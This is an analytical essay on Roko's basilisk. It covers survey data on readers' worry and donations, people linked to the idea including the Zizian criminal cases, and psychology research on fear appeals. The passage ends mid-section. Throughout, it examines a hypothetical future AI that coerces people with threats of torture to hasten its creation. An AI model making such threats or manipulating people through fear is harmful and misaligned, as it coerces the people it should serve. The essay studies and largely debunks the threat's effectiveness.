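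The pressure account seems to fit a sincere fundraiser better, since the fundraiser tells donors they will suffer badly if they refuse. The fundraiser might answer that the threat comes from the AI and that passing on a warning is no more coercive than forecasting a storm, but a forecast doesn't make a storm more likely. By the basilisk argument's own logic, an appeal that persuades 50 people in 1,000 gives the AI more reason to punish the other 950. A fundraiser who really believed the argument would be endangering most of the audience to raise money from a few.

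Fear can still be a legitimate part of persuasion. In *A Normative Pragmatic Model of Making Fear Appeals*, Innocenti (2011) asks how speakers can reasonably press people to act by describing a danger. She thinks the leading theories focus too much on what happens in the audience's minds and neglect the speaker and the design of the message. A fundraiser could responsibly warn donors about an AI that escapes human control, give the evidence, and explain how the money would reduce the risk. A fundraiser who used the basilisk would have no good evidence that the AI would punish anyone, and could not show that giving makes a donor safer.

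The person who makes a frightening appeal may also see it very differently from the person who receives it. In *Scoping the ethical principles of cybersecurity fear appeals*, Dupuis and Renaud (2020) consulted people on both sides about using fear to make computer users more careful. A simple way to take both sides into account is to ask whether the appeal would still work if the speaker explained its weaknesses. The lecturer explains them as part of her job. If the fundraiser told donors that the AI would probably do better to bluff, and that nobody knows whether giving makes them safer, few would still have a reason to pay out of fear.

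## What a 2016 survey found about worry and donations

For six years, people argued about how many readers the basilisk had frightened, with almost no figures to go on. In spring 2016, the organiser of LessWrong's community survey included a whole section on the basilisk, thinking that one or two questions would leave too much room for speculation. Respondents also reported their donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so it was possible to check whether people who feared the AI gave more.

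### Who answered

The LessWrong Diaspora Survey ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and drew 3,083 respondents, about twice as many as the previous survey. It grew out of market research for FortForecast, a website the organiser was creating, according to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. The "diaspora" was the large group of readers who had drifted from LessWrong to related blogs and forums. Of those who answered a question about their reading, only 13% regularly read LessWrong, while 64% regularly read Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander had written most of the questionnaire.

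Respondents chose to take part, so they weren't a random sample of this community or of the public. Their median age was 26, more than four in five were male, and just over half lived in the United States.

Of the 2,077 people who answered the first basilisk question, 1,521 (73.2%) knew what the thought experiment was, 158 (7.6%) had only heard of it, and 398 (19.2%) hadn't heard of it. A third of respondents were missing from the basilisk section, but that isn't suspicious in itself. The questionnaire was long, many people gave up partway, and only about 55% rated their interest in politics, going by the figures in *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four*. The organiser also checked whether people were avoiding the subject, and found that only eight had skipped the first basilisk question but answered the one about depression that followed the section.

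That check can't detect people who believed the argument but said they had never heard of it, or people who found the idea so upsetting that they had stopped reading these sites by 2016.

Asked where they had come across the argument, 323 respondents named Roko's own post, the most common answer. Yudkowsky had removed the post within hours, so some of them may have read a copy or misremembered. Another 314 named RationalWiki, 234 LessWrong's wiki, 222 word of mouth, 171 Reddit, 71 a news article, 61 *xkcd* and 194 some other source. About four in five had therefore learned of the argument from somebody other than Roko, and the versions they encountered sometimes differed on what he was arguing.

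### How many thought the argument was correct

The next question was whether "Roko's argument for the Basilisk" was correct. Of the 1,469 people who answered, 1,055 (71.8%) said no and 75 (5.1%) said yes. The other 339 (23.1%) said the argument was correct but its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons.

The 5.1% surprised the organiser, who knew many LessWrong users personally and had expected at most a couple of percent. Eight of the 75 had said earlier that they didn't know what the basilisk was. Others may have been joking. Bloggers in this community talk of a "lizardman constant", the 4% or 5% of people who will agree to anything in a survey, including that shape-shifting lizards run the world. The organiser regretted not asking whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus, to see how many respondents would say yes.

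A later organiser did ask people, in LessWrong's 2023 survey, to estimate the probability that Obama was secretly a hippopotamus. Of the 513 who answered, only three put it above two-thirds. The two surveys aren't quite comparable, because typing in a silly number takes more effort than ticking a silly box, but jokers probably don't account for all 75. The 2016 questionnaire also had a trap, a made-up story called *Synthesis* in a list of fiction. Seven people claimed to have read all of it, and only one of them also said the basilisk argument was correct.

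It is harder to tell what the remaining believers meant by "correct". A person who accepts Roko's reasoning should think that arguments like it are dangerous to hear. Of the 75, 20 said such arguments were dangerous for decision-theoretic reasons, and another 16 said they were dangerous for both decision-theoretic and social reasons. The other 39 saw no decision-theoretic danger. Perhaps they thought the logic was valid but didn't expect anyone to build the AI. The organiser had also heard, second-hand, that Roko had come to think people could trade with a future superintelligence for rewards as well as punishments, and someone with that view might accept the argument without worrying about it.

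Of all respondents, 809 (53.4%) thought basilisk-like arguments weren't dangerous. The most common reason for thinking they were dangerous, given by 253 people (16.7%), was that they make everybody involved look foolish. Another 194 (12.8%) saw some other social danger, such as a cult using them. Smaller groups thought they were dangerous because of both decision theory and social reasons (136, or 9%), decision theory alone (63, or 4.2%), or something else (54, or 3.6%).

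The organiser found it interesting that the share of people who feared only the decision theory (4.2%, or 63 people) was close to the share who thought the argument correct (5.1%). The similarity is mostly a coincidence, since only 20 people were in both groups. About two-thirds of the 63 hadn't said that Roko was right.

### How long people worried

The organiser asked people whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk. Of those who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worry about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. The organiser then asked for the longest time they had spent worrying about it.

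| Longest span of worry | People | Share of all 1,518 who answered | Share of the 804 who had worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% | – |
| A few seconds | 237 | 15.6% | 29.5% |
| A minute | 298 | 19.6% | 37.1% |
| An hour | 176 | 11.6% | 21.9% |
| A day | 40 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Two or three days | 28 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| A week | 12 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| One to three months | 7 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
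| Nine months or more | 6 | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the published write-up, the organiser said that 93.8% of the people who worried did so for no more than an hour. That figure is wrong because it includes the 714 respondents who never worried. Of the 804 who did, 711 (88%) worried for an hour or less and 93 (12%) for a day or more. The latter share is nearly twice what the write-up implies. The organiser's broader point still holds, since two-thirds of the worriers stopped within a minute.

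But the answers to the two questions conflict. 331 people reported anxiety, yet 804 gave a length of time for their worry, so at least 473 reported worrying without reporting anxiety. Most likely, they didn't count a moment's unease as anxiety until they saw "a few seconds" in a list of answers. The 535 people who chose a few seconds or a minute are enough to account for the difference. Either a fifth or a half of these respondents had ever worried about the basilisk, depending on which question is used. The answers giving longer times are less sensitive to wording, and in those, about 6% of respondents reported worrying for a day or more and a little under 1% for a month or more.

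That last group is only 13 people, so a few joke answers could change it a lot. The figure is hard to interpret even if everyone answered sincerely. Four people said they had worried for years, but this could mean years of lost sleep or an unpleasant thought that came back every few months. Nobody asked how bad the worry was, or whether it had interfered with work or sleep.

When surveyed, 29 people (1.8%) said they were worried about the basilisk, and another 60 (3.7%) said they were worried only because they worry about everything. The organiser suspected that the questionnaire had caused some of this worry, because it had just repeated the words "basilisk" and "worry" many times.

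The organiser also compared the answers with those in the section on mental health, partly to test the "referendum on autism" suggestion in *Slate*. Autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the idea, but the link was much stronger for anxiety disorders and especially for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), a condition in which people find it hard to let go of unwanted thoughts. *Slate* therefore seems to have named the wrong condition. Respondents with schizophrenia seemed less likely to have felt anxious, contrary to the organiser's expectation, but this may only reflect how few of them there were. All these results are associations among volunteers who reported their own diagnoses, and they concern anxiety, not whether people accepted the argument.

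### What believers and worriers gave

Critics had long suspected that the institute made money from the basilisk, deliberately or not. The organiser thought the accusation serious enough to look into.

The results appear to support this. People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute, and their typical gift was larger. People who had worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to have donated, whether or not they believed in it. The organiser said this second result was probably the survey's strongest evidence that the institute profits from the basilisk, though not necessarily through anything the institute did.

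Believers gave little, $6,601 altogether or about $88 each. They made up 5.1% of the people who answered the question and accounted for roughly 5% of the money reported. They were more likely to donate than other respondents but gave no more per person, presumably because the largest donors were among the people who rejected the argument. By comparison, a single fundraiser later that year brought the institute $589,248 from 251 donors.

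Among people who had worried, the most common donation was $10. The organiser remarked that giving so little would be a surefire way to get tortured if the threat were real, since Roko's AI punishes people who give less than they could. That is a fair point about the typical worrier, but a frightened person might still send $10 as a token. The most common donation also doesn't show whether a few people gave a great deal out of fear.

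Two other comparisons count against the idea that fear led people to donate. People who said they had been anxious only because they worry about everything gave less on average than everybody else. The 339 who thought the argument correct but inapplicable were about as likely to donate as those who rejected it outright. If many people had followed the insurance argument and paid to be safe from a threat they thought improbable, one would expect to find them in that middle group.

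The organiser warned against relying on any of the donation figures, because one believable false answer could badly distort them. The total was only around $130,000, so a false claim of $50,000 would make up more than a third of it. That claim would be hard to catch if the respondent filled in the rest of the questionnaire carefully, while a false claim of a million dollars would be easy to catch.

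These answers also can't show how much the institute lost in donations because of the basilisk, since someone who didn't donate because they found the affair ridiculous looks the same in the data as someone who was never going to. Asked what had been wrong with LessWrong at its peak, one respondent quoted in the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* called the basilisk a "Rational Devil" and "silly and mildly off-putting". Another complained that people were so fixated on how ridiculous it was that they ignored more plausible ideas about acausal trade. The organiser was fairly sure that lost donations and damage to the institute's cause outweighed any profit, but had no figures for this either.

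The organiser didn't believe there was a deliberate scheme and challenged anyone who did to produce hard evidence. Roko's criticism of the institute's plans would also have been an odd fundraising pitch, and nothing in the survey suggests the institute ever used it as one.

### Why worriers might give more anyway

People who take the dangers of AI seriously are more likely than others to donate to an institute that works on them. They are also more likely to worry about the basilisk, because it is hard to fear a superintelligent AI without thinking somebody might build one. The survey's organiser thought this explained the link between worry and donations, and a calculation with hypothetical numbers shows that it easily could.

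Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are seriously concerned about AI. Of those 200, 40% have worried about the basilisk and 30% donate. Among the other 800, 10% have worried about it and 5% donate. Suppose also that worrying about the basilisk has no effect on whether anyone donates.

| | Have worried | Of whom donate | Have never worried | Of whom donate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI (200) | 80 | 24 | 120 | 36 |
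| Not concerned (800) | 80 | 4 | 720 | 36 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 160 | 28 (17.5%) | 840 | 72 (8.6%) |

The worriers are twice as likely to donate, just as in the survey, though nobody in the example gave a cent out of fear.

The donations could also have come before the worry, the reverse of what the critics supposed. By Roko's reasoning, a person who had just sent the institute $10 had more cause to feel targeted than someone who had never heard of it. Donors also probably spent more time on the sites where people discussed the basilisk. The organiser surveyed everyone only once and didn't ask whether they had donated before or after first hearing the argument.

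Even if fear accounted for the whole difference, it would have moved few of the believers. If one in ten of the other respondents donated, then about 15 of the 75 believers did, and seven or eight of those would have donated anyway. The other seven or eight are about 0.5% of the people who answered the question, well below the response rate of just under 2% that the AI needed to break even in the earlier example of 1,000 hearers. Fear may also have moved some people who didn't believe the argument, but they are even harder to tell apart from people who donated out of ordinary concern about AI.

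The organiser doubted that the survey could ever separate fear of the basilisk from fear of AI in general, because the first is one kind of the second and a person who reports being worried about AI might mean either. That seems too pessimistic, since the singularity goes well in Roko's scenario, and somebody can therefore fear the AI in it without expecting AI to wipe out humanity, or the other way round. The organiser released a public version of the answers, and an analyst could use such data to compare people who worried about the basilisk with people who didn't but were equally concerned about AI in general. If those who worried about the basilisk still gave more, the critics would have a better case, though it would remain unclear whether the worry or the giving came first.

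### Later surveys and better questions

The 2016 counts appear to be the only ones of their kind. LessWrong's surveys shrank afterwards, to about 300 responses in 2017 and 61 in 2020, then grew to 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023. The 2023 results cover a wide range of topics, including cryonics, but include no question about the basilisk.

A repeat of the survey might well come out differently. Most of the respondents would be new. Fewer than a third of 2023 respondents said they had taken an earlier survey, and the *2022 Survey Results* suggest that people find LessWrong and then age out of it, since the average age hardly rose between 2009 and 2016. The newer respondents also expect advanced AI much sooner. In 2023 their median guess for the singularity was 2040, and 15.6% of them worked on or studied AI, up from 3.5% in 2016. The threat might seem nearer to such people, and more of them could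 help speed up the AI's creation, as the 2026 version of the threat requires.

To find out whether fear changes what people do, a new survey would need to ask when they first heard the argument, when they first gave money or took a job in AI, and how dangerous they thought AI was before that. It should also ask directly whether the basilisk ever led them to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. The possible answers should include giving less, leaving the field and avoiding the subject, since fear could cause those too. The 2016 survey didn't ask respondents about their motives, though people aren't always good judges of them.

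An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could recruit people who already know the argument and are uneasy about it, give a random half of them a good explanation of why the AI would do better to bluff, and offer everyone a small sum to keep or donate. If fear motivates some of the donations, the people who read the explanation should donate less often. A more obvious design would be to show the argument to half of a group of strangers and see whether they give more, but that would mean frightening people. With either design, the difference might be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% of people donating to 8%, at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each half, but only 331 respondents in 2016 said the basilisk had ever made them anxious.

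## People whose conduct has been linked to the idea

The 2016 survey counted people who worried but couldn't show what they did afterward, which accounts of particular people sometimes can. If the basilisk moved someone in the way Roko supposed, that person believed in the threat and helped create the AI because of it. In the well-known cases, people were often afraid but did very little to help create the AI.

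### The nightmares and Roko's regret

Roko gave the example of a person at the Singularity Institute. In the passage preserved on LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk*, he wrote that the person wished to remain anonymous and was "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares".

Only Roko reported that somebody at the institute lost sleep over the idea, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. He didn't report that the person did anything as a result. They were presumably already helping, so fear could at most have made them work harder or give more. It might equally have made them want to quit. An AI gains only from people who wouldn't have helped anyway, so this person is a poor example to use as evidence that the threat works.

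A researcher who had shared a home with Roko in Oxford described the people around the institute differently in late 2010. The researcher had never heard any of them promise to make severe sacrifices, and said that the institute's leaders favoured a balanced life and were wary of fanatics. The researcher had passed up better-paid work for the chance to do good efficiently, with interesting colleagues, on a project that seemed meaningful, and did not mention fear of punishment as a reason. The account may be flattering, because the researcher was a friend of the institute answering awkward questions in public.

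Roko returned to LessWrong in December 2010 and said he wished he had never come across these ideas. IFLScience's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes his complaint that he had acquired the tools to do himself great potential harm through a moment's carelessness. He also told readers that three smart people now thought it was a bad idea to spread the argument, and that two of them had originally seen no harm in it. Another user pointed out that Roko seemed to have changed his mind after talking to Yudkowsky, so his regret wasn't independent confirmation that the idea was dangerous.

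Roko donated to charities that worked on existential risk and planned to continue, which was also a result of the link he wished he had never clicked. One reader therefore asked him how finding the link could have been a loss overall. The reader was assuming that the donations did some good. The question also suggests that Roko donated because of what he had read about the future in general, before he had any reason to fear being punished.

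In what appear to be his comments in the same discussion, *Best career models for doing research?*, Roko said he had spent five years on the subject, including time at the institute and in Oxford, and felt that the knowledge hadn't been worth it. He wrote that people who try to do good "bear all the costs", capture a tiny fraction of the benefit and almost certainly fail. He said he would see what he could do about "quant jobs", meaning mathematical work in finance, but it is unclear from the comments whether he wanted to fund large donations or leave the cause altogether. He had given the same reasons the day before the basilisk post, when he complained that altruism doesn't benefit the altruist.

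The fear seems to have changed how he talked about the idea, since he warned other people away from it. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* reports that some LessWrong users went further and tried to work out how to erase evidence of themselves, so that a future AI couldn't reconstruct a copy of them to torture. The article is hostile to LessWrong and doesn't say how many users did this. If the report is true, the threat certainly moved these people to act, but hiding from an AI does nothing to help create it, so the threat would have failed in its purpose.

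### What LaSota feared and what she did

The best-known case is Ziz LaSota, a blogger who came to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on the dangers of AI. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that she had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, she would be "tortured until the end of the universe" by a coalition of all unfriendly AIs.

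This is close to the reverse of what Roko described. His AI punishes people who know about existential risk and don't do enough about it, while LaSota's coalition punishes people who do try, presumably because they get in its way. Somebody who gave in to Roko's AI would donate more, and somebody who gave in to LaSota's would stop trying. In the terms used earlier for weighing opposite threats, her fear belongs to *q* rather than *p*. So we can't tell whether a person's terror of being tortured by a future AI would make them help or quit unless we know which AI they have in mind.

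LaSota described this period in her blog post *Net Negative*, relying on what she called old, frayed memories, mainly from 2016. She had started donating to the Singularity Institute in 2012, when she was first reading about existential risk, and planned to found a startup and give away the proceeds. By 2016 she was telling two friends and a staff member at the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, that she was "suffering from basilisks". When they pressed her for details, she refused because she thought sharing them might do harm. She didn't say in the post what these basilisks were, so they may not have been the same as the threat in the *Times*.

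At a workshop on AI safety that year, LaSota became afraid that her efforts would do the world more harm than good. She asked someone there whether they expected this too, and they said yes. She then proposed that a small group examine her for at least a day. If enough of them agreed that she would do more harm than good, she would leave the movement for good, stop reading anything it published and try to live an ordinary life. That didn't happen, and the person she had asked eventually told her she would probably do more good than harm if she took a course in "circling", a group exercise in talking openly about feelings. She began to apply for one.

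She was therefore ready to stop trying, which is exactly what the hostile AIs would have wanted. But the reason she gave was that she might make things worse for everybody else, not that she wanted to escape torture. When the verdict changed, she went back to planning a startup, although she said she was still suffering from the ideas.

In a later reply under the post, apparently also hers, she wrote that she was "still orienting my life around saving the world". She no longer funded the institute or the Center for Applied Rationality, but she linked this to what she saw as their misconduct. If she believed in the coalition's threat, she seems to have defied it. This is her own account, and people writing about their own resolve seldom mention the times it failed. But nothing in the post suggests that fear of punishment made her help an AI or give up trying to stop a bad one.

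The idea's clearest effect on her conduct was that she kept the details from people who wanted to help, so none of them could have told her whether the ideas made sense.

### The criminal cases

A small group formed around LaSota, and outsiders named it the Zizians after her. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists, whom radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI had drawn together. The authorities have linked the group to six deaths since 2022, and two of the dead were themselves members. These are the main cases:

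| Event | Person charged | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a landlord in California in 2022, during which a member of the group died | Two members | Awaiting trial in early 2026 |
| Killing of the same landlord in January 2025 | Another member | Charged, with no trial by February 2026 |
| Killing of Michelle Zajko's parents in Pennsylvania in 2022 | Zajko | Charged in June 2026 |
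| Shootout in Vermont in January 2025, in which a border agent and a member of the group died | Teresa Youngblut | Pleaded not guilty to murder; prosecutors are seeking the death penalty |
| Discovery of three members living in trucks in Maryland in February 2025 | LaSota, on a federal gun charge | Pleaded not guilty; preparing for trial in November 2026 |

None of the cases had gone to trial by February 2026, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. At the time, Zajko faced a charge of lying to a gun dealer in Vermont, and police had called her a person of interest in her parents' deaths. She was charged with murdering them in June. Ramer reported in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* that the authorities don't believe she acted alone.

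LaSota is not charged with any of the deaths. She is charged in federal court with having guns and ammunition while a fugitive, and could get up to 15 years in prison, according to *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian report that draws on the *Baltimore Banner*. Fenton (2026), a *Banner* reporter, wrote on 12 November in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would conduct her own defence. The authorities have called her the group's apparent leader, but that is an allegation about her role, not a finding that she ordered or took part in a killing.

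### Whether the idea explains the violence

The alleged victims don't fit the idea that LaSota's sentence about endless torture led to the deaths. They are a landlord, a member's parents and a border agent who had stopped a car, and as far as the reports describe them, none was building an AI or hindering one. Neither threat gives anyone a reason to kill a landlord, since obeying Roko's AI would mean working or paying to create it, and obeying LaSota's coalition would mean not interfering with its future.

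The idea also can't be what distinguishes the group, because many thousands of people have heard of it and hundreds of respondents to the 2016 survey had felt anxious about it.

The idea could also have mattered less directly. For example, a person who expects to be tortured whatever they do might care less about going to prison. Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, told the *New York Times* that expecting AI to either bring utopia or kill everybody is already some way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. That may well be right, but many people think the stakes are that high without fearing that they will be singled out for punishment. LaSota had attended the center's workshops, so Salamon had an interest in how people explained the group.

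*The Zizians*, a critical account published under the pseudonym Mojave, lists Roko's basilisk among the group's philosophical interests, along with functional decision theory, ideas about the two hemispheres of the brain, and moral progress. If any of the group's ideas is connected to violence, its views about threats seem a more likely candidate than the basilisk. In *Net Negative*, LaSota recalled warning the person at the workshop that she would retaliate if they used what she had told them in confidence to push her out of the community. She reasoned that deterrence was necessary because, if the right thing to do were always to surrender, "the right thing would always lose".

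But the retaliation she had in mind was a critical post on LessWrong. Most people who believe in resisting threats never hurt anyone, and a general belief in deterrence does little to explain a particular killing. Messages or testimony at the trials might provide evidence of motive. So far, the evidence shows only that a person who feared something like the basilisk led a group whose members face murder charges.

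### Politeness and jokes

Many more people have done something small with a future AI in mind. In December 2024, the publisher Future surveyed more than 1,000 people about how they talk to AI. About 70% said they were polite to it, and 12% said they were polite in case of a robot uprising. In April 2025, a user of the social network X wondered how much OpenAI had spent on electricity because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied that it was tens of millions of dollars well spent, adding "you never know".

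The 12% figure probably doesn't measure fear. Some people will pick an uprising from a list of reasons for good manners because it is the funny answer. Even those who meant it were only admitting to something that takes almost no effort. In the insurance argument, if the punishment is as bad as 10 billion units and the effort of typing "thank you" is as bad as a thousandth of a unit, typing it is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 10 trillion. Someone can therefore say it as insurance while thinking the danger wildly unlikely, and their courtesy doesn't show that they would give up an evening or a week's pay.

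Roko's threat is also meant to make people hasten the AI's arrival, and thanking a chatbot doesn't do that. Even if all 12% were sincere, it's possible that none of them were responding to Roko's threat.

Their worry doesn't require any unusual decision theory, because a company can store conversations and a later system could in principle read them.

The singer Grimes made a version of the joke closer to Roko's, in which people protect themselves by supporting the AI. A press release for her 2018 song "We Appreciate Power" said that simply by listening to it, people would show their support to future AI overlords and make them "less likely to delete your offspring". Grimes had already put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a music video in 2015. Elon Musk thought of the same pun three years later, found that she had already used it and wrote to her, and the two began a relationship. This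 is probably the best-documented case of the basilisk leading anyone to act, though fear played no part in it.

People often joke about things they half believe, so a joke can hide a real worry. One test would be to charge chatbot users ten cents for each "thank you." Those who stopped would have been polite out of habit or for fun, while those who kept paying, and said the uprising was the reason, would have been acting on that worry. They would still have to be asked whether they feared punishment for rudeness or for failing to help build the AI.

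### Gifts and changes of career

The basilisk argument depends on somebody giving money, or taking a job in AI, because they fear that a future AI would otherwise punish them. There is no documented case of this. The closest is Roko's lottery scheme, which he proposed partly to keep donors safe and partly to make altruism affordable.

People who donated money because they feared punishment by a future AI might keep it secret. Admitting that they feared a machine that doesn't exist would be embarrassing, and anyone who took the threat seriously might think it wrong to spread the idea by explaining. A few such donations could easily have gone unnoticed.

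A large effect would have been easier to notice. Some critics suspected the institute of profiting from the basilisk, and their best evidence would have been a named donor who had paid out of fear.

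## What research on threats and punishment says about action

Because there is no documented case, research on other threats is the best guide to how people would respond to Roko's AI. In *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans*, the user who defended the threat in April 2026 calls an argument compelling if knowing it predictably changes what a person does, not just what they believe. By that standard, the basilisk argument starts with several disadvantages. The punishment is extreme but remote and improbable, and people who take it seriously disagree about what the AI would want from them.

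### Warnings that frighten people

A fear appeal, such as a picture of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet, is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by presenting a threat. Researchers often explain these messages with Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992. According to the summary in *Effects of immediate and distant health consequences*, a person first judges how bad the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the danger seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge whether the recommended action would avert it (response efficacy) and whether they can carry out that action (self-efficacy).

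People who think they can avert the danger tend to act on it, which Witte calls danger control. People who think they can't avert it try to manage their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoiding the subject, playing down the threat and rejecting the message among the ways they do this.

Most people who hear the basilisk argument probably agree that endless torture would be terrible but don't think it will happen to them. *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging* describes a similar response to pollution, in which people accept that certain industrial chemicals are harmful but assume that their own water is clean.

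People who feel threatened then have to judge whether helping the AI would keep them safe. Roko's post gave them little reason to think it would, and a rival AI might punish them for helping. Witte's model therefore predicts that frightened readers will mostly try to stop thinking about the threat.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this and other theories by combining 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. In each study, some people received a frightening message and others received a milder one or none. The frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If 10% of people would have done something anyway, an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 16%.

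In the earlier example of 1,000 hearers, the AI broke even if the threat made just under 2% comply, so a gain of six percentage points would be more than enough. But far fewer than 10% of people would give away most of their money or change careers without a threat. If 1% would, the same effect raises the figure only to 1.7%. That gain of 0.7 points is below the break-even level, so the AI loses by punishing the rest.

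Some kinds of message worked better than others:

| What the message did | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Assured people that the action works or that they can do it | 0.43 |
| Gave no such assurance | 0.21 |
| Asked for something people do once | 0.43 |
| Asked for something people do repeatedly | 0.21 |
| Recommended one specific action | 0.30 |
| Made several vague recommendations | 0.26 |

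The threat from Roko's AI calls for years of donations or work, with no assurance that they will help, so it resembles the weaker messages in the first two comparisons. Vagueness seems to matter less, since the difference between 0.30 and 0.26 could easily be chance. But even the vague messages included general advice, such as to eat better and exercise more. A person who fears a future AI can't tell whether it would want them to speed up AI research or make it safer.

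The severity of the punishment also adds less to a threat's effect than one might think. Messages that stressed only how bad a danger was had no clear effect on behaviour, though they did change attitudes and intentions. Messages that also stressed people's own risk did change behaviour. In the 21 samples that compared high with moderate levels of fear, the more frightening message did no better. That is a small set of studies, but it suggests that threatening people with a million years of torture instead of one year would do little more to make them act.

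Under a strict reading of Witte's model, frightening people without offering them a remedy should backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of this; messages without any assurance still had a small positive effect. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reported results closer to Witte's model. They accepted only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured behaviour, and found six. In those, the threat made a difference only when efficacy was high. Six studies are very few, but they measured what people did, whereas many in Tannenbaum's larger collection measured only attitudes or intentions.

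Fear is much easier to produce than action. In the 71 samples that measured fear, fear appeals raised it by one standard deviation, more than three times the average effect on the other outcomes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, by Sato and Takasaki, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

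*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined 158 comparisons, most of them from the 2015 collection. Messages had about twice the effect when they said the recommended action would avert the danger (0.35, against 0.18). Telling people that they were capable of the action made no clear difference. This makes Roko's threat less likely to move people to act, because almost anyone can send money, but nobody can say that sending it makes the sender safer.

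In one experiment from the 2015 collection, Smart and Fejer (1974) gave people warnings about marijuana and about a fictional drug. The marijuana warnings had almost no effect on people's intentions, but the warning about the fictional drug had a very large one (1.66). Presumably people had no experience or earlier opinion of the fictional drug that could make them doubt the warning. A warning about a hypothetical AI has the same advantage. But obeying Roko's AI would require large sacrifices, whereas people gave up nothing by deciding not to take a drug that nobody sells.

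About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín examined were about health. In the 11 comparisons about the environment, the average effect was only 0.06, perhaps because the danger is more remote and one person can do little about it. Both are also true of a future AI.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 11 ways of encouraging climate action, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Provoking negative emotions raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, the largest gain of the 11. The researchers also offered everyone a tedious task of picking out numbers, and paid for a real tree for each page completed. People in the negative-emotion group completed fewer pages than those who had read a literary passage instead. Some may have run out of time, since the methods that reduced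 tree planting also took the longest, but some methods still had negative effects after the researchers adjusted for this. People have likewise passed on the basilisk story far more readily than they have acted on it.

A threat can also make people angry. Psychologists use the term reactance for the resistance people feel when a message seems to restrict their freedom. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combined 42 results on anger and found that the angrier a message made people, the less it tended to persuade them (a correlation of −0.23). The commenter who told Roko to expect a mob with pitchforks was predicting similar anger.

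### Unlikely outcomes that people dread

According to the insurance argument, people should multiply a harm by its probability. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) objected that nearly all theories of risky choice describe people as making this sort of calculation and neglect the role of emotion. A vivid picture of torture may be just as upsetting when the chance of torture is one in a billion as when it is one in a thousand.

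Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, compared outcomes that stir strong feelings with outcomes that don't. In one experiment they asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20. The typical answer was $1 when the chance of loss was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a short, painful electric shock, the typical answers from other people were $7 to avoid a 1% chance and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Researchers call this weak response to changes in probability "probability neglect".

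If people feel the same way about a future AI, arguing over whether *p* is one in 500 or one in a million will do little to change how they respond. That would make the threat more effective, because its low probability is the most obvious reason to ignore it. But the 1% chance in the experiment is 10,000 times one in a million, so the experiment is weak evidence about dangers that unlikely. Participants were also naming a price for complete safety, which nobody can buy from Roko's AI. They offered only a few dollars, which might explain why someone uneasy about the basilisk would send a token gift, but not why they would change careers.

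The evidence for this effect has also weakened. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Klein and colleagues in 2018. They tested the finding about attractive prizes, in which people preferred money to a more emotional prize when both were certain but preferred the emotional prize when both were unlikely. They found a very small effect in the opposite direction (−0.08). They didn't test the result about shocks, so the replication doesn't refute it, but it is a reason not to rely on a single experiment from 2001.

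Hsee and Rottenstreich argued in 2004 that strong feelings also make people less sensitive to amounts. A 2021 replication had mixed results, according to FORRT's entry on *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*. It supported the claim that people respond less to the monetary value of music books than to the same value in cash, but the effect was tiny.

This second kind of insensitivity would count against the basilisk. The insurance argument relies on an enormous *L* to make up for a tiny *p*. A person who reacts to the image of torture and ignores the numbers isn't doing the calculation that is supposed to persuade them. They may be frightened at any probability, but they won't become much more frightened when the punishment grows from ten years to ten million.

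### Certainty and severity in criminal punishment

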